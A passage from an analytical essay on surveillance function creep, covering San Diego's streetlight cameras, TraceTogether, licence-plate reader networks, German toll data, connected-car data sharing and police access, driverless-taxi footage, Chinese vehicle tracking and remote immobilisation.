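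The second step was the easiest to avoid. Every five minutes, software in each lamp turned the video into anonymous code that recorded, for example, the size and speed of a passing vehicle. The traffic project used this code, but the lamp still stored the video for five days, and by 2020 the city allowed only law enforcement to access the video. In November 2019 the City Attorney told the council that it could set the storage time to zero, but the city kept the video.

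Police did not issue a written procedure for using the cameras until March 2019, seven months after their first request for footage. By August 2019 they had viewed video in more than 140 investigations, as often as 20 times a month, the Los Angeles Times reported. The City Attorney's breakdown of the first 246 cases includes 44 homicides or attempted homicides, 36 robberies or burglaries, 33 armed assaults and 79 serious traffic incidents. Vandalism and illegal dumping account for 12, or about 5%. Police had come to use the footage routinely, but mostly for crimes that nearly everyone wants them to solve. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

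According to Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance*, police accessed the streetlights at least 35 times in five days during the Black Lives Matter protests of May and June 2020, and were now investigating misdemeanours as well as felonies. Marx, who broke the story for Voice of San Diego, observed that the definition of a serious crime had expanded. The records the outlet obtained mostly concern vandalism, looting and objects thrown at police or passing vehicles.

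The San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage* reports that detectives obtained footage 322 times before the shutdown and called it critical or helpful in 185 cases. If the 322 total and the count of protest searches measure the same thing, the protest searches were about 11% of all use. They were far from the main use, but 11% is a lot for five days in a two-year programme.

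In September 2020 the mayor had the cameras switched off until the city had rules for them, as Wray (2023) reported. In 2022 the council adopted a surveillance ordinance, which requires council approval for such technology and a yearly review. In August 2023 the council approved cameras on 500 streetlights, this time with licence-plate readers and openly for the police, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). This was one of the ordinance's first major results, and the new system was more powerful than the old one.

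That system lasted about three years. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted report by the broadcaster KPBS, describes how it lost support. In October 2026 one councillor who had repeatedly voted for the plate readers turned against them because immigrants feared them. In November allegations emerged that police had used them to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end their use and 5–2 to reject the policy for the streetlight cameras. Balc's *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (2026) explains that the council rejected the streetlight policy because the city could not separate the two systems in its contract of nearly $12 million. Officers lost access on 17 November, and the city arranged for the deletion of any data that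 police had not already taken as evidence.

The mayor, who had defended the cameras a month earlier, said San Diego had some of the strongest safeguards in the country but "safeguards alone are not enough". The ordinance did not prevent the alleged misuse, but because it required regular council votes, the city could stop using the cameras much more easily than under an ordinary multi-year contract. Still, most of the council had voted to keep the cameras five months earlier under the same ordinance, so it took a scandal for the review to have any effect.

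### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones, and later small tokens, exchanged identifiers over Bluetooth and recorded each encounter. When a user tested positive, the records went to the health ministry, which could link the identifiers to phone numbers. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

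On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, replied that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code allows police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation. Ministers said that police had used this power on TraceTogether data once, in a murder case. According to Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*, uptake had passed 70% two weeks earlier, partly because people expected the system to become compulsory in public places.

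The minister in charge told parliament that he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. An opposition speaker from the Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in the government had corrected him for so many months. As Kornweitz would predict, nobody had to decide to open the health data to police, because the general law already covered that data.

The government admitted its error on 8 January and introduced an urgent bill on 1 February. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), the bill gave legal force to the ministers' statements. The law lets police use the contact data only to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including murder, kidnapping, rape and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that if such an investigation uncovers a lesser offence, prosecutors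 cannot use the data to prove it.

The law therefore stopped the creep from the third step to the fourth, but for as long as the system ran, it also kept in place a police use that the government had promised would not exist. Singapore retired the system in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records from the murder case. There is no public evidence that police used the system against government critics. An exemption written in March 2020 would have kept the original promise and hardly hindered police, who seem to have wanted the data only once in the first ten months.

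### Licence-plate reader networks

Police were always the intended users of American licence-plate readers, so the expansion in their use has been from one kind of police work to another. Cities mostly bought the cameras to find stolen cars and suspects. Flock Safety, the largest supplier discussed in recent disputes, lets agencies search each other's cameras, so a city that buys a few dozen for its own streets may be contributing to a national database.

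The best evidence on protests comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Officers must enter a reason for each search, and for protest-related searches they often entered only "protest". More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of such searches, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently searched 425 camera networks for any red vehicle seen during a certain period. Three agencies searched dozens of times for an animal-rights group known for civil disobedience.

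Some of the searches protected demonstrators. Police in Wichita, Kansas, logged 22 searches in response to a tip about someone planning harm during protests, and other searches may have concerned real crimes that the officer did not name. EFF acknowledges this but argues that the cameras record everyone who drives to a protest, no matter who the police are looking for.

In these logs, a little over 1% of the agencies ran a search that they labelled as protest-related. Even 999 such searches would be less than 0.01% of the total. On this evidence, some agencies will certainly search for protesters, but this is very unlikely to be the main use. The true number of protest searches is probably higher, because about 20% of all searches, or roughly 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation". If one in a thousand of those concerned a protest, these unlabelled protest searches would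 outnumber the labelled ones.

Immigration enforcement is a larger and more systematic use. When a car passes a reader, software compares its plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that agencies across the country use a list that targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Once an agency allows the comparison, no local officer has to type a search or give a reason, so little of this activity would appear in a search log.

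Flock has no contract to give ICE its data, but the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE gets the data through cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. The Border Patrol had direct access during a trial in the first half of 2025. Flock has since paused the trial, but local officers have run searches on behalf of federal agents and lent them logins. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found that Californian police were illegally sharing data with agencies in other states, some of which searched it on behalf of ICE.

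People dispute whether this is repression. Under the narrow definition, ICE's search for someone with a deportation order is law enforcement. Under the wide definition, a system that makes immigrants as a group afraid to drive to work or school might count as repression. This use of the cameras is clearly function creep, at least in cities that bought them to fight local crime and whose councils never agreed to help with deportations.

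Flock has said it will require officers to choose a specific crime from a list. This should reduce careless searches, but an officer who wants to hide the purpose of a search can pick a plausible offence. A required case number that an outside auditor could check would be harder to fake.

Many cities have cancelled their contracts with Flock. Common Dreams counted 82 cancellations in 28 states since 2021, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026. That is about 2% of the number of agencies in EFF's logs, and cities that cancel don't always stop reading plates. Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July 2026 (Curl, 2026, *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*), but in October they went ahead with a trial of plate readers from another company, Axon. The city council voted 9–6 to block the trial, one vote short of the ten it needed (Rainey, 2026,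 *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

### German toll data

Since January 2005 Germany has charged heavy lorries for using its motorways, and the toll system records where and when each lorry drives. The toll act allows the data to be used only for toll purposes, and it bars transfer, use or seizure under any other law. Singapore lacked this second clause. In 2005 the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, concluded that the act in principle gives prosecutors no access to the data.

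Pressure to open the data began almost immediately, as the third step would lead one to expect. After the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl, some called for investigators to be given access, and the civil liberties group Humanistische Union responded in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*. When an interior minister announced a bill to lift the restriction, the group replied in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had passed the toll law only on condition that the data stayed closed. State justice ministers argued about it again in 2017. Their chairman, a Free Democrat, recalled in the FDP's *Mautdaten* that officials had sworn the data would be used only for billing.

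The restriction has held for over twenty years, though the collection and use of toll data have expanded somewhat within the toll system. A 2021 Bundestag bill covered the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls and regulatory offences. A later bill (Bundestag, 2025) created a legal basis for collecting toll data through an app on the driver's own phone. These changes keep the data with the toll authorities, but each one leaves more data for a future government to open up if it repeals the restriction.

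The toll covers lorries, which may have helped. Police would gain less from its data than from a record of every car, and they have their own plate readers under separate rules. But the restriction may have made some of the crimes that prompted these debates harder to solve.

A statute can also fail to prevent misuse when officials ignore or misread it. In late 2021 police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. Through the local health office they obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca, a Covid check-in app, although German infection law barred this use. Prosecutors later apologised. The ban was as clear as the one in the toll act, but the records existed and the health office was willing to release them.

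### Exposure notification

In the spring of 2020 Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing system that kept records of who had met whom out of officials' hands. Phones broadcast random identifiers that changed every few minutes, and each phone stored the ones it received. A user who tested positive could choose to publish the keys behind their own identifiers. Other phones downloaded these keys and checked them against their stored identifiers. Google explained that the matching happened on the device and that the system did not collect location. Because no authority held the contact records, a court order to the health ministry would have produced nothing useful.

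Governments had reasons to want a central list, which helps officials trace outbreaks and contact people who ignore a warning on their phones. But Bluetooth tracing apps needed a level of access that iPhones normally deny, and Apple refused to grant it to centralised designs. Opderbeck (2022), in *Contact Tracing Apps*, recounts how Apple and Google's software favoured decentralised designs and how Germany chose one after some debate. Two private companies thus limited what elected governments could build, a precedent that might trouble even people who welcome the result.

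Police are not known to have obtained a contact history through the system. But in 2021 researchers found that Android phones also copied the identifiers into a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google issued a fix. Police who seized and unlocked a phone might also have learned something from it. The system ran for only about three years, so it was never under political pressure for two decades, as the German toll data was.

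It is still a counterexample to Kornweitz's view that function creep is how any algorithmic system works. The design determined what officials could learn, and they could not use a later change of policy to recover records that nobody had collected.

### Whether anyone could have known

| System | Identifying records within officials' reach | Law shut police out from the start | Known police use |
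|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego streetlights | Yes, for five days | No | Routine, including at protests |
| TraceTogether | Yes, after upload | No | One murder case, then limited by law |
| Plate-reader networks | Yes | No, built for police | Routine, including immigration and protests |
| German toll data | Yes | Yes | None lawful |
| Luca | Yes | Yes | Unlawful, in Mainz |
| Exposure notification | No | Varied by country | None known |

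The information in the two middle columns was available when each system started, and together the columns predict police access fairly well. Where officials could access identifying records and no statute excluded the police, the police used them. A statute kept the police out in one case but not in another. The six cases are not a random sample, since they leave out systems that never caused a dispute, but the mechanism is simple enough that the pattern probably holds more widely. It should also apply to data that cars send to manufacturers.

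People did predict this at the time. Early in the pandemic, the liberal Brennan Center for Justice's *Government Access to Mobile Phone Data for Contact Tracing* warned that health agencies might easily share such data with law enforcement. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Apple–Google Partnership to Fight COVID-19* recommended making contact data unavailable to police. The risk was hardly an obscure or partisan worry, and San Diego's council could have found it by reading its own contract.

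The fifth step is harder to predict from a system's design. Singapore restricts public protest far more tightly than the United States does, yet the known police uses of TraceTogether data were limited to serious crime, while police in San Diego and more than 50 American agencies searched for people at demonstrations. One likely reason is the difference in how many people could search and how much they had to explain. From February 2021, Singapore's single national police force could use the data only for seven categories of offence, whereas thousands of agencies could search Flock's network by entering a reason in a text box. Singapore's government also has other ways to deal with protesters, so it had less need for contact data than its restrictions on protest might suggest.

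## What connected and driverless cars let governments see and stop

Modern cars record where they go and how their drivers behave, and they send much of this data to the manufacturer. As with San Diego's streetlights, the records can identify people and no general U.S. statute keeps the police from obtaining them, so the police are likely to ask for them. But here private companies hold the records, and they vary widely in how much they store and what they require from the police before handing it over.

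### From the sensor to the police

Sensors in a connected car measure its position, speed, braking and much else. Telematics equipment sends some of this data over a mobile network to the manufacturer, which uses it for repairs, software updates and emergency calls. The manufacturer may share the data with partners such as insurers and advertising firms. Some of it reaches data brokers, which trade in personal information.

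Connected cars can collect very large volumes of data. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024), a study of Google's dashboard software, found that one manufacturer's cars recorded their speed about 25 times a second, or 90,000 times in an hour's drive. The manufacturer's privacy policies covered only 110, or about 13%, of the kinds of vehicle data that the researchers found in the code. Much of the collection plausibly benefits drivers. But *How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars*, a 2026 review by Chougule, Chamola and colleagues, concludes that weak transparency and patchy regulation make unauthorised access and overlong storage worse.

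Police who have a car can often copy past routes and phone contacts from its dashboard computer. They can also send the manufacturer a legal demand for stored records, or ask it to track a car live. Forbes reported in 2017 that General Motors' OnStar service had helped police follow a drug suspect's Chevrolet from Houston into Louisiana in 2007. Agencies can also buy location data from brokers, as any other customer can.

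The FBI used an in-car assistance system as a hidden microphone. A federal appeals court ruled against the practice in 2003, but only because the eavesdropping stopped the system from providing its emergency service. That reasoning would not protect a driver whose car could transmit conversations to the FBI and still provide the emergency service.

### The 2026 vehicle study

The best recent evidence on commercial sharing comes from a September 2026 study by Northeastern University and Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes the method. The researchers parked 21 cars from model years 2022 to 2025, one at a time, in a tent that blocked radio signals, and connected each to a Wi-Fi point that logged its outgoing traffic. They also drove the cars, sometimes braking hard and swerving to imitate a reckless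 driver. They tested every available function of 30 companion apps, which owners use to unlock or find their cars, and they accepted every request for consent.

*Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* (James, 2026) reports that 19 of the 21 vehicles contacted at least one third party. The apps shared more. *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 28 of the 30 sent data to an advertising or analytics firm, and seven sent personal details such as a name, email address or precise location. Four General Motors apps and those of Honda, Nissan and Lincoln sent the car's identification number with an email address or location. The researchers worried most about such combinations because a company can use them to match a car to a consumer profile it already has.

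The results also varied among General Motors cars. The Cadillac Lyriq and Chevrolet Blazer were among the cars that contacted the most advertising and analytics companies. The Buick Envista produced no advertising or tracking traffic, so a connected car can evidently work without contacting advertisers.

Carmakers replied that drivers opt in to the sharing. Consumer Reports answered that drivers often don't know what they are agreeing to, and that some companies warn them the car may not work if they refuse. Honda responded to the findings by telling an analytics vendor to delete the location data it had received.

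The study measured commercial sharing and did not test whether any government received the data. Much of the traffic was encrypted, so the researchers could identify where it went more confidently than what it contained. They also could not tell from traffic leaving the car what a manufacturer later sent on from its own servers. The findings matter for government access mainly because police can approach each additional company that has a copy, and the driver may never have heard of that company.

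### What carmakers require from police

In 2014 the American car industry promised to require a warrant or court order before giving location data to law enforcement, except in emergencies or with the customer's consent. Two US senators, Wyden and Markey (2024), asked the companies whether they kept this promise. Of the 14 companies whose policies they described, eight did not keep it. Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, Volkswagen, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz and Kia accepted a subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, though Volkswagen required a warrant for more than seven days of data.

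GM, Honda, Ford, Tesla and Stellantis required a warrant, and Hyundai required a warrant or another court order. Volvo told the senators that it now required a warrant too, according to Senator Wyden's office (2024). These policies can change quickly. Ford adopted its rule only after talking to Wyden's staff. A year before the senators' letter, Mozilla's review of car privacy policies, *It's official*, found that Hyundai promised to comply with lawful requests "whether formal or informal".

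The amount of data a company keeps matters at least as much as the legal demand it requires:

| Company | Required for location data in 2024 | Location data it said it held |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Warrant | Only from serious safety events, such as a crash |
| Honda | Warrant | Up to 7 years |
| Hyundai | Warrant or other court order | Up to 15 years |
| Toyota | Subpoena | Up to 10 years |
| Mercedes-Benz | Subpoena | The last place the car parked |

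Honda had a stronger legal rule than Mercedes-Benz, but police with a warrant could learn where a Honda customer had driven over the previous seven years. Mercedes-Benz could tell police almost nothing about where a customer had been the year before. Its policy is probably safer for someone who attended a protest and fears an investigation long afterwards.

The senators said car data could reveal, among other things, whether someone had attended a protest, a place of worship or an abortion clinic. This supports the claim that a government could use the data for repression. The senators did not report any case of a government doing so or count the requests the companies received, so their survey cannot show how often police ask for data or why. Drivers would also struggle to learn of requests for their own data, because only Tesla, of the companies that answered, had a policy of telling customers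 about government demands when the law allowed it.

### The case against General Motors

GM was one of the companies that required a warrant from police, but it also sold its customers' driving data for years. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM and OnStar collected precise locations as often as every three seconds. The companies then sold location and driving records, including hard braking and speeding, without properly informed consent. Some buyers supplied insurers, which could use the records to set premiums.

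Many of these drivers had enrolled in a programme called Smart Driver, which GM presented as a way to improve their driving. Mozilla's *Your driving data for the price of a gumball* quotes the senators' finding that GM also shared location data on drivers who had activated the car's internet connection without joining Smart Driver. GM described the data as de-identified, but people's movements can still identify them, as in the Baltimore aerial surveillance case.

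The Commission's order, which became final in January 2026, bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Smalley reported that in May 2026 California authorities and local prosecutors fined the company more than $12 million and imposed a similar five-year ban that also covers data brokers. Honda had received only about 26 cents for each car whose data it shared with the broker Verisk, and Hyundai about 61 cents.

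The cases against GM concerned consumers' consent and did not establish that police had bought the records. They do show a gap in GM's warrant policy. The policy applied when police asked GM for records, but it could not control what other companies did with the copies GM had already shared.

### Footage from driverless taxis

Driverless taxis also film the people around them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, says its cars have up to 29 cameras. The cars need them to drive, but the recordings are also useful to detectives.

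The only published count of police demands for driverless-car footage is small and dates from 2023. The Star's *Eyes everywhere*, a syndicated Bloomberg investigation, found nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Arizona's Maricopa County, and one for footage from Cruise, then its rival. Others may have been under seal. The cases included a murder, burglaries, hit-and-runs, aggravated assaults and an attempted kidnapping, but no protest offences were listed.

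*Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels* (Schneier, 2023) reports that police received footage soon after each warrant Bloomberg reviewed, but that it did not always help. In the murder case, detectives obtained hours of video from Waymo cars that had passed around the time of the shooting, but none of it showed the suspect's vehicle. In Mesa, Arizona, a teenager said a man had tried to force her into his car beside a waiting Waymo. The Waymo's recording contradicted her account, and the detective closed the case.

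Some of these warrants start from a place and time rather than a known car or suspect. Phoenix New Times reported that police in Chandler, Arizona, asked Waymo to search its database for any of its vehicles near a collision and preserve their video. One Waymo had filmed a vehicle that matched the suspect's. Police could make the same kind of request about a demonstration. Waymo blurs faces and number plates in the footage it provides, but two of the San Francisco warrants asked for "a true and accurate depiction" of the recordings, apparently to get around the blurring.

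By 2025 Los Angeles police were publishing such video. They posted a Waymo clip of a hit-and-run on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD publishes crime footage it got from a Waymo driverless car*. That summer demonstrators in the city vandalised Waymos during protests against immigration raids, apparently because they feared that police would use the recordings. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reported that there is no evidence police did. Nobody outside the company can easily check, because the figure in Google's transparency report, nearly 290,000 government requests for the first half of 2025, covers all its products and every country.

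Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before giving police footage. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* welcomes the policy but notes that accepting a "court order" weakens it, since some orders are easier to get than a warrant. Still, the policy seems to discourage requests in minor cases. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes several crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo and fled, police asked for video and never received it, and the investigation ended. Waymo cites privacy. A former prosecutor suspects that it is also protecting itself from liability, though the article offers no evidence for this. An officer who doesn't think a minor crash is worth a warrant application will probably not apply for one just to look through footage of a crowd, but a police unit determined to identify the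 organisers of a protest might well do so.

### Direct state access in China

Electric cars in China report their location to government-backed monitoring centres, so the government does not have to ask the manufacturer for it. A national standard from 2016 requires electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles to send their position, speed, battery condition and dozens of other measurements through the manufacturer's system at least every 30 seconds. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were complying, including Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Ford and General Motors.

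Officials cited safety, planning for charging stations, and preventing subsidy fraud. The last two are easy to believe. Some manufacturers had claimed subsidies for vehicles that hardly existed, and a central record of real driving would expose them. Batteries can also catch fire, and early warning of a fault could save lives. But none of these aims obviously requires a continuous record of where each identifiable car is. Checking subsidy claims would require only the total distance driven, and detecting battery faults would mostly require battery data.

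Shanghai's monitoring centre told the Associated Press that it held vehicle identification numbers but not owners' names. This does little to protect owners' identities, because police can look up the owner from the number. The centre said it would share data with police on a formal request but had not yet done so. It also said it had helped a government inquiry into a vehicle fire. There is no publicly documented case of officials using this system to find or punish a dissident. That is only modest evidence that it has not happened, because Chinese courts and media would be unlikely to reveal it.

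The trackers in Xinjiang, a region of western China, had a security purpose from the start. In February 2017 officials in its Bayingolin prefecture ordered all vehicles to carry satellite trackers by the end of June, and told petrol stations to refuse fuel to cars without one. Officials said that terrorists used cars for transport and as weapons, and that the trackers would also help recover stolen vehicles. The danger was real, since attackers had driven cars into crowds in Beijing in 2013 and in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in 2014. But the order covered everybody, including people the police didn't suspect of anything.

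In the same year the regional government greatly expanded the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims, eventually holding perhaps a million people without ordinary trials. Police used a data platform to help decide whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that the system tracked the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It alerted officers when the person buying petrol for a car was not its registered owner. Officials questioned the people the system flagged and sent some to camps.

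This is repression on any reasonable definition, and vehicle tracking was part of it. It is harder to establish how much the Bayingolin trackers added, because published accounts do not show whether their data reached the platform, and police also had checkpoints and roadside cameras that recorded passing cars. The two Chinese systems collect similar location data, but the documented repression comes from a region where the government had already decided to treat a whole population as suspect. This fits the evidence from Georgia that political decisions matter more than the equipment. It also means that officials could very quickly use the electric-car system for repression if they wanted to, because they already receive its data.

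### Stopping a car from a distance

A car that accepts commands over a network can be stopped remotely. A company's server sends the command to the car's modem, which passes it to the computers that control the starter or engine. The mildest version only prevents a parked car from starting. OnStar can also gradually cut a stolen car's power while someone is driving it. GM introduced this service in 2009 for use once police have the car in sight.

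The command to disable a car usually comes from a company, at the request of the owner or the police or for its own reasons. Lenders use separate devices that block the starter when a borrower misses a payment, and The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American cars had them. Unauthorized people can also gain access. In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. In 2015 two security researchers cut the power to a Jeep on a motorway from several miles away, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

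A driverless taxi is even easier to stop, because its operator already controls where it goes. In July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it, Neuman reported. Police treated the call as a report of a real firearm. The teenagers stayed in the car until officers arrived, though police noted that they had been free to get out. No warrant was involved, because the company itself detected the behaviour, stopped the car and alerted the police.

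None of these cases is repression, but some suggest how a government might use the same controls. During the truckers' protest in Ottawa in 2022, tow-truck firms were reluctant to remove the lorries, and the Canadian government used emergency powers to compel them. Ordering a manufacturer to immobilise vehicles would involve far fewer people. With robotaxis, a government might only need to order the operator to keep them away from an area. Waymo suspended its service in downtown Los Angeles during the 2025 protests after people set its cars on fire, and a government could ask for the same thing to keep a crowd small.

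Americans have argued most about systems that stop impaired people from driving. Under the infrastructure act of 2021, the US road safety agency must require new cars to detect drunk or impaired drivers and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. Critics such as Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, call this a kill switch. In 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against Massie's proposal to block funding for the requirement, and it rejected another such proposal in January 2026. The agency missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

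The label is misleading if it suggests that police could activate the system remotely. The act describes a system that monitors the driver and responds within the car. The act does not require a network connection, give police access or provide for commands from outside the car. Supporters cite an estimate in the act that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

The critics still have two reasonable worries. One is that the system will make mistakes. If cars made 300 million trips a day and the system wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in 100,000, it would strand 3,000 people a day, some of them on the way to a hospital. The other is function creep, since a later law could require the system to report its findings or accept outside commands. Congress could reduce the second risk now by barring the system from storing or transmitting what it detects, and the system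 could still stop drunk drivers.

### Messages between cars

Engineers considered the risk of government tracking from the beginning when they designed vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which a car broadcasts its position, speed and direction about ten times a second so that nearby cars can avoid a collision. The receiving cars need to verify that a message is genuine, but they don't need to identify the sender. The US Department of Transportation said in an early fact sheet, *Connected Vehicles and Your Privacy*, that it was committed to preserving drivers' privacy in such a system.

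The American design gives each car short-lived digital certificates, typically 20 a week. The car signs its messages with one certificate and switches to another about every five minutes. The certificates do not contain the owner's name, the number plate or the vehicle identification number.

A single issuer could keep a list of which car received which certificates, so the design divides the work. A registration authority knows which car sent each request but cannot read the certificates it passes on. A certificate authority creates the certificates without knowing which car each one is for, because the requests reach it mixed with those from many other cars.

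The system also has to exclude a car that sends false messages, without exposing its earlier journeys. Two more bodies, called linkage authorities, make this possible. In simplified form, authority 1 holds a secret number s₁(t) for the car in week t, and authority 2 holds s₂(t). Each finds the next week's number with a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

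s₁(t+1) = H(s₁(t)) and s₂(t+1) = H(s₂(t)).

For the car's j-th certificate that week, each authority turns its secret number into a code, p₁(t, j) or p₂(t, j). The certificate carries a tag that combines the two:

L(t, j) = p₁(t, j) ⊕ p₂(t, j),

where ⊕ means comparing the codes bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither authority can calculate the tag alone. To exclude the car in week t, the system publishes both s₁(t) and s₂(t). Other cars can then calculate its tags for that week and all later ones and ignore its messages. They cannot calculate the tags for earlier weeks, because that would mean running H backwards.

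This is much stronger than a promise not to look, but it has limits. Twenty certificates at five minutes each cover 100 minutes of driving, so someone who drives seven hours a week must use each one about four times, and anybody who recorded the messages could link those journeys. A dense network of receivers could also follow a car through a change of certificate, because a new certificate that appears where the old one disappeared, moving at the same speed, presumably belongs to the same car. In a 2015 test on a Dutch university campus, researchers with receivers at two junctions could place a security vehicle in the correct part of the campus 78% of the time. A government that could compel all the authorities to cooperate could also undo the separation between them.

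The certificates also protect only the broadcast messages. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) lists traffic-signal control and traffic monitoring among the applications that use location data. A city that collects such data on its own servers could recreate San Diego's problem. The car may also be sending its location to the manufacturer under its real identification number. Cameras can still read its number plate, which is why Schwartz and Cao (2026), in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, want police to need a judge's approval to search those records. Few American cars use the protected system, so the best privacy design in the industry covers very little of the data that cars now send. The government proposed in 2017 to make vehicle-to-vehicle equipment compulsory but withdrew the plan in 2023.

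### What came of the DARPA contests

The US military did much to advance driverless cars. In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. To further that goal, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best entry covered less than 8 miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, when a Stanford University team won $2 million. A third contest in 2007 added city streets and traffic rules. Google hired several of the leading competitors for the project that became Waymo.

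The armed forces missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. The best-known product of the contests is a taxi service that gives hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. So military funding did not make military use, or repression, the main use of this technology. The police requests resulted from a commercial decision to put many cameras on each car and store the footage, and a company with no military history could just as easily have made that decision.

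This is a single case, and it is well known because it became a successful consumer product, so we can infer little from it about how often military technology becomes a civilian product. It is evidence against the idea that a technology's origin determines its main use. Armies are still developing driverless supply and combat vehicles, and the war in Ukraine has given them a strong reason to continue.

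### Foreign and domestic governments

American officials treat connected cars as a serious danger when the Chinese government might exploit them. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars passenger vehicles with certain connectivity or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware with such links in model year 2030. The department's reasons were that a foreign government might collect sensitive data about Americans or take control of their cars.

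Some members of Congress want to go further. Techdirt reports that a bill from two Michigan Democrats would keep Chinese cars from crossing the border even for a day trip. One sponsor, Senator Elissa Slotkin, called such a car a "traveling surveillance package" whose data goes "straight back to Beijing". Techdirt's Karl Bode thinks the bills also serve to protect American carmakers from cheaper competitors, and their sponsors do mention jobs. China's reporting standard for electric cars applies to vehicles in China, so it does not prove Slotkin's claim about a car visiting Michigan. But Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and an American regulator would have difficulty finding out whether one had done so. Chinese officials have had the same worry about American cars, and in 2021 the Chinese army barred Teslas from its sites because of their cameras.

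The rule does not restrict a driver's own government from getting car data. A car with no Chinese parts can comply while sending ten years of location history to a manufacturer that releases it in response to a subpoena. EPIC's *On the Road to Risk*, an overview by an American privacy group, finds that state laws, federal efforts and enforcement actions have begun to address car privacy but leave major gaps. Since 2015, federal law has given a car's owner or lessee ownership of the data in its crash recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a collision. Others generally need consent or a court's permission to retrieve it. No equivalent federal statute covers the years of location data on a manufacturer's servers.

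There is good reason to treat the American and Chinese governments differently, because Americans can vote out their own officials and challenge them in court but have no such power over China's intelligence services. But an American driver has much more to fear from American police, who can arrest them. Wyden and Markey argue that the most important step a carmaker can take is to avoid receiving or storing location data. This would reduce both risks, since police couldn't demand data the company doesn't have and foreign spies couldn't steal it.

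## How governments facing unrest buy surveillance AI

Most of the evidence on streetlights, toll records and cars comes from individual cases, but purchase records allow a broader test. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts for purchases of facial recognition. They found that local police bought more of it after unrest, and places with more of it were less prone to unrest later. The companies that won the contracts later produced more software, including for private customers.

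### Purchases after unrest

The data on unrest come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of leader, or threats, such as threats to boycott. Censorship could have hidden some events, but Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and the researchers found similar numbers in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

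The economists listed 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and looked for contracts with them. They found contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 signed by police and other public security agencies. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Some of these contracts may have had little to do with recognising faces, because the public security category includes "smart city" offices and some of the companies also make hardware.

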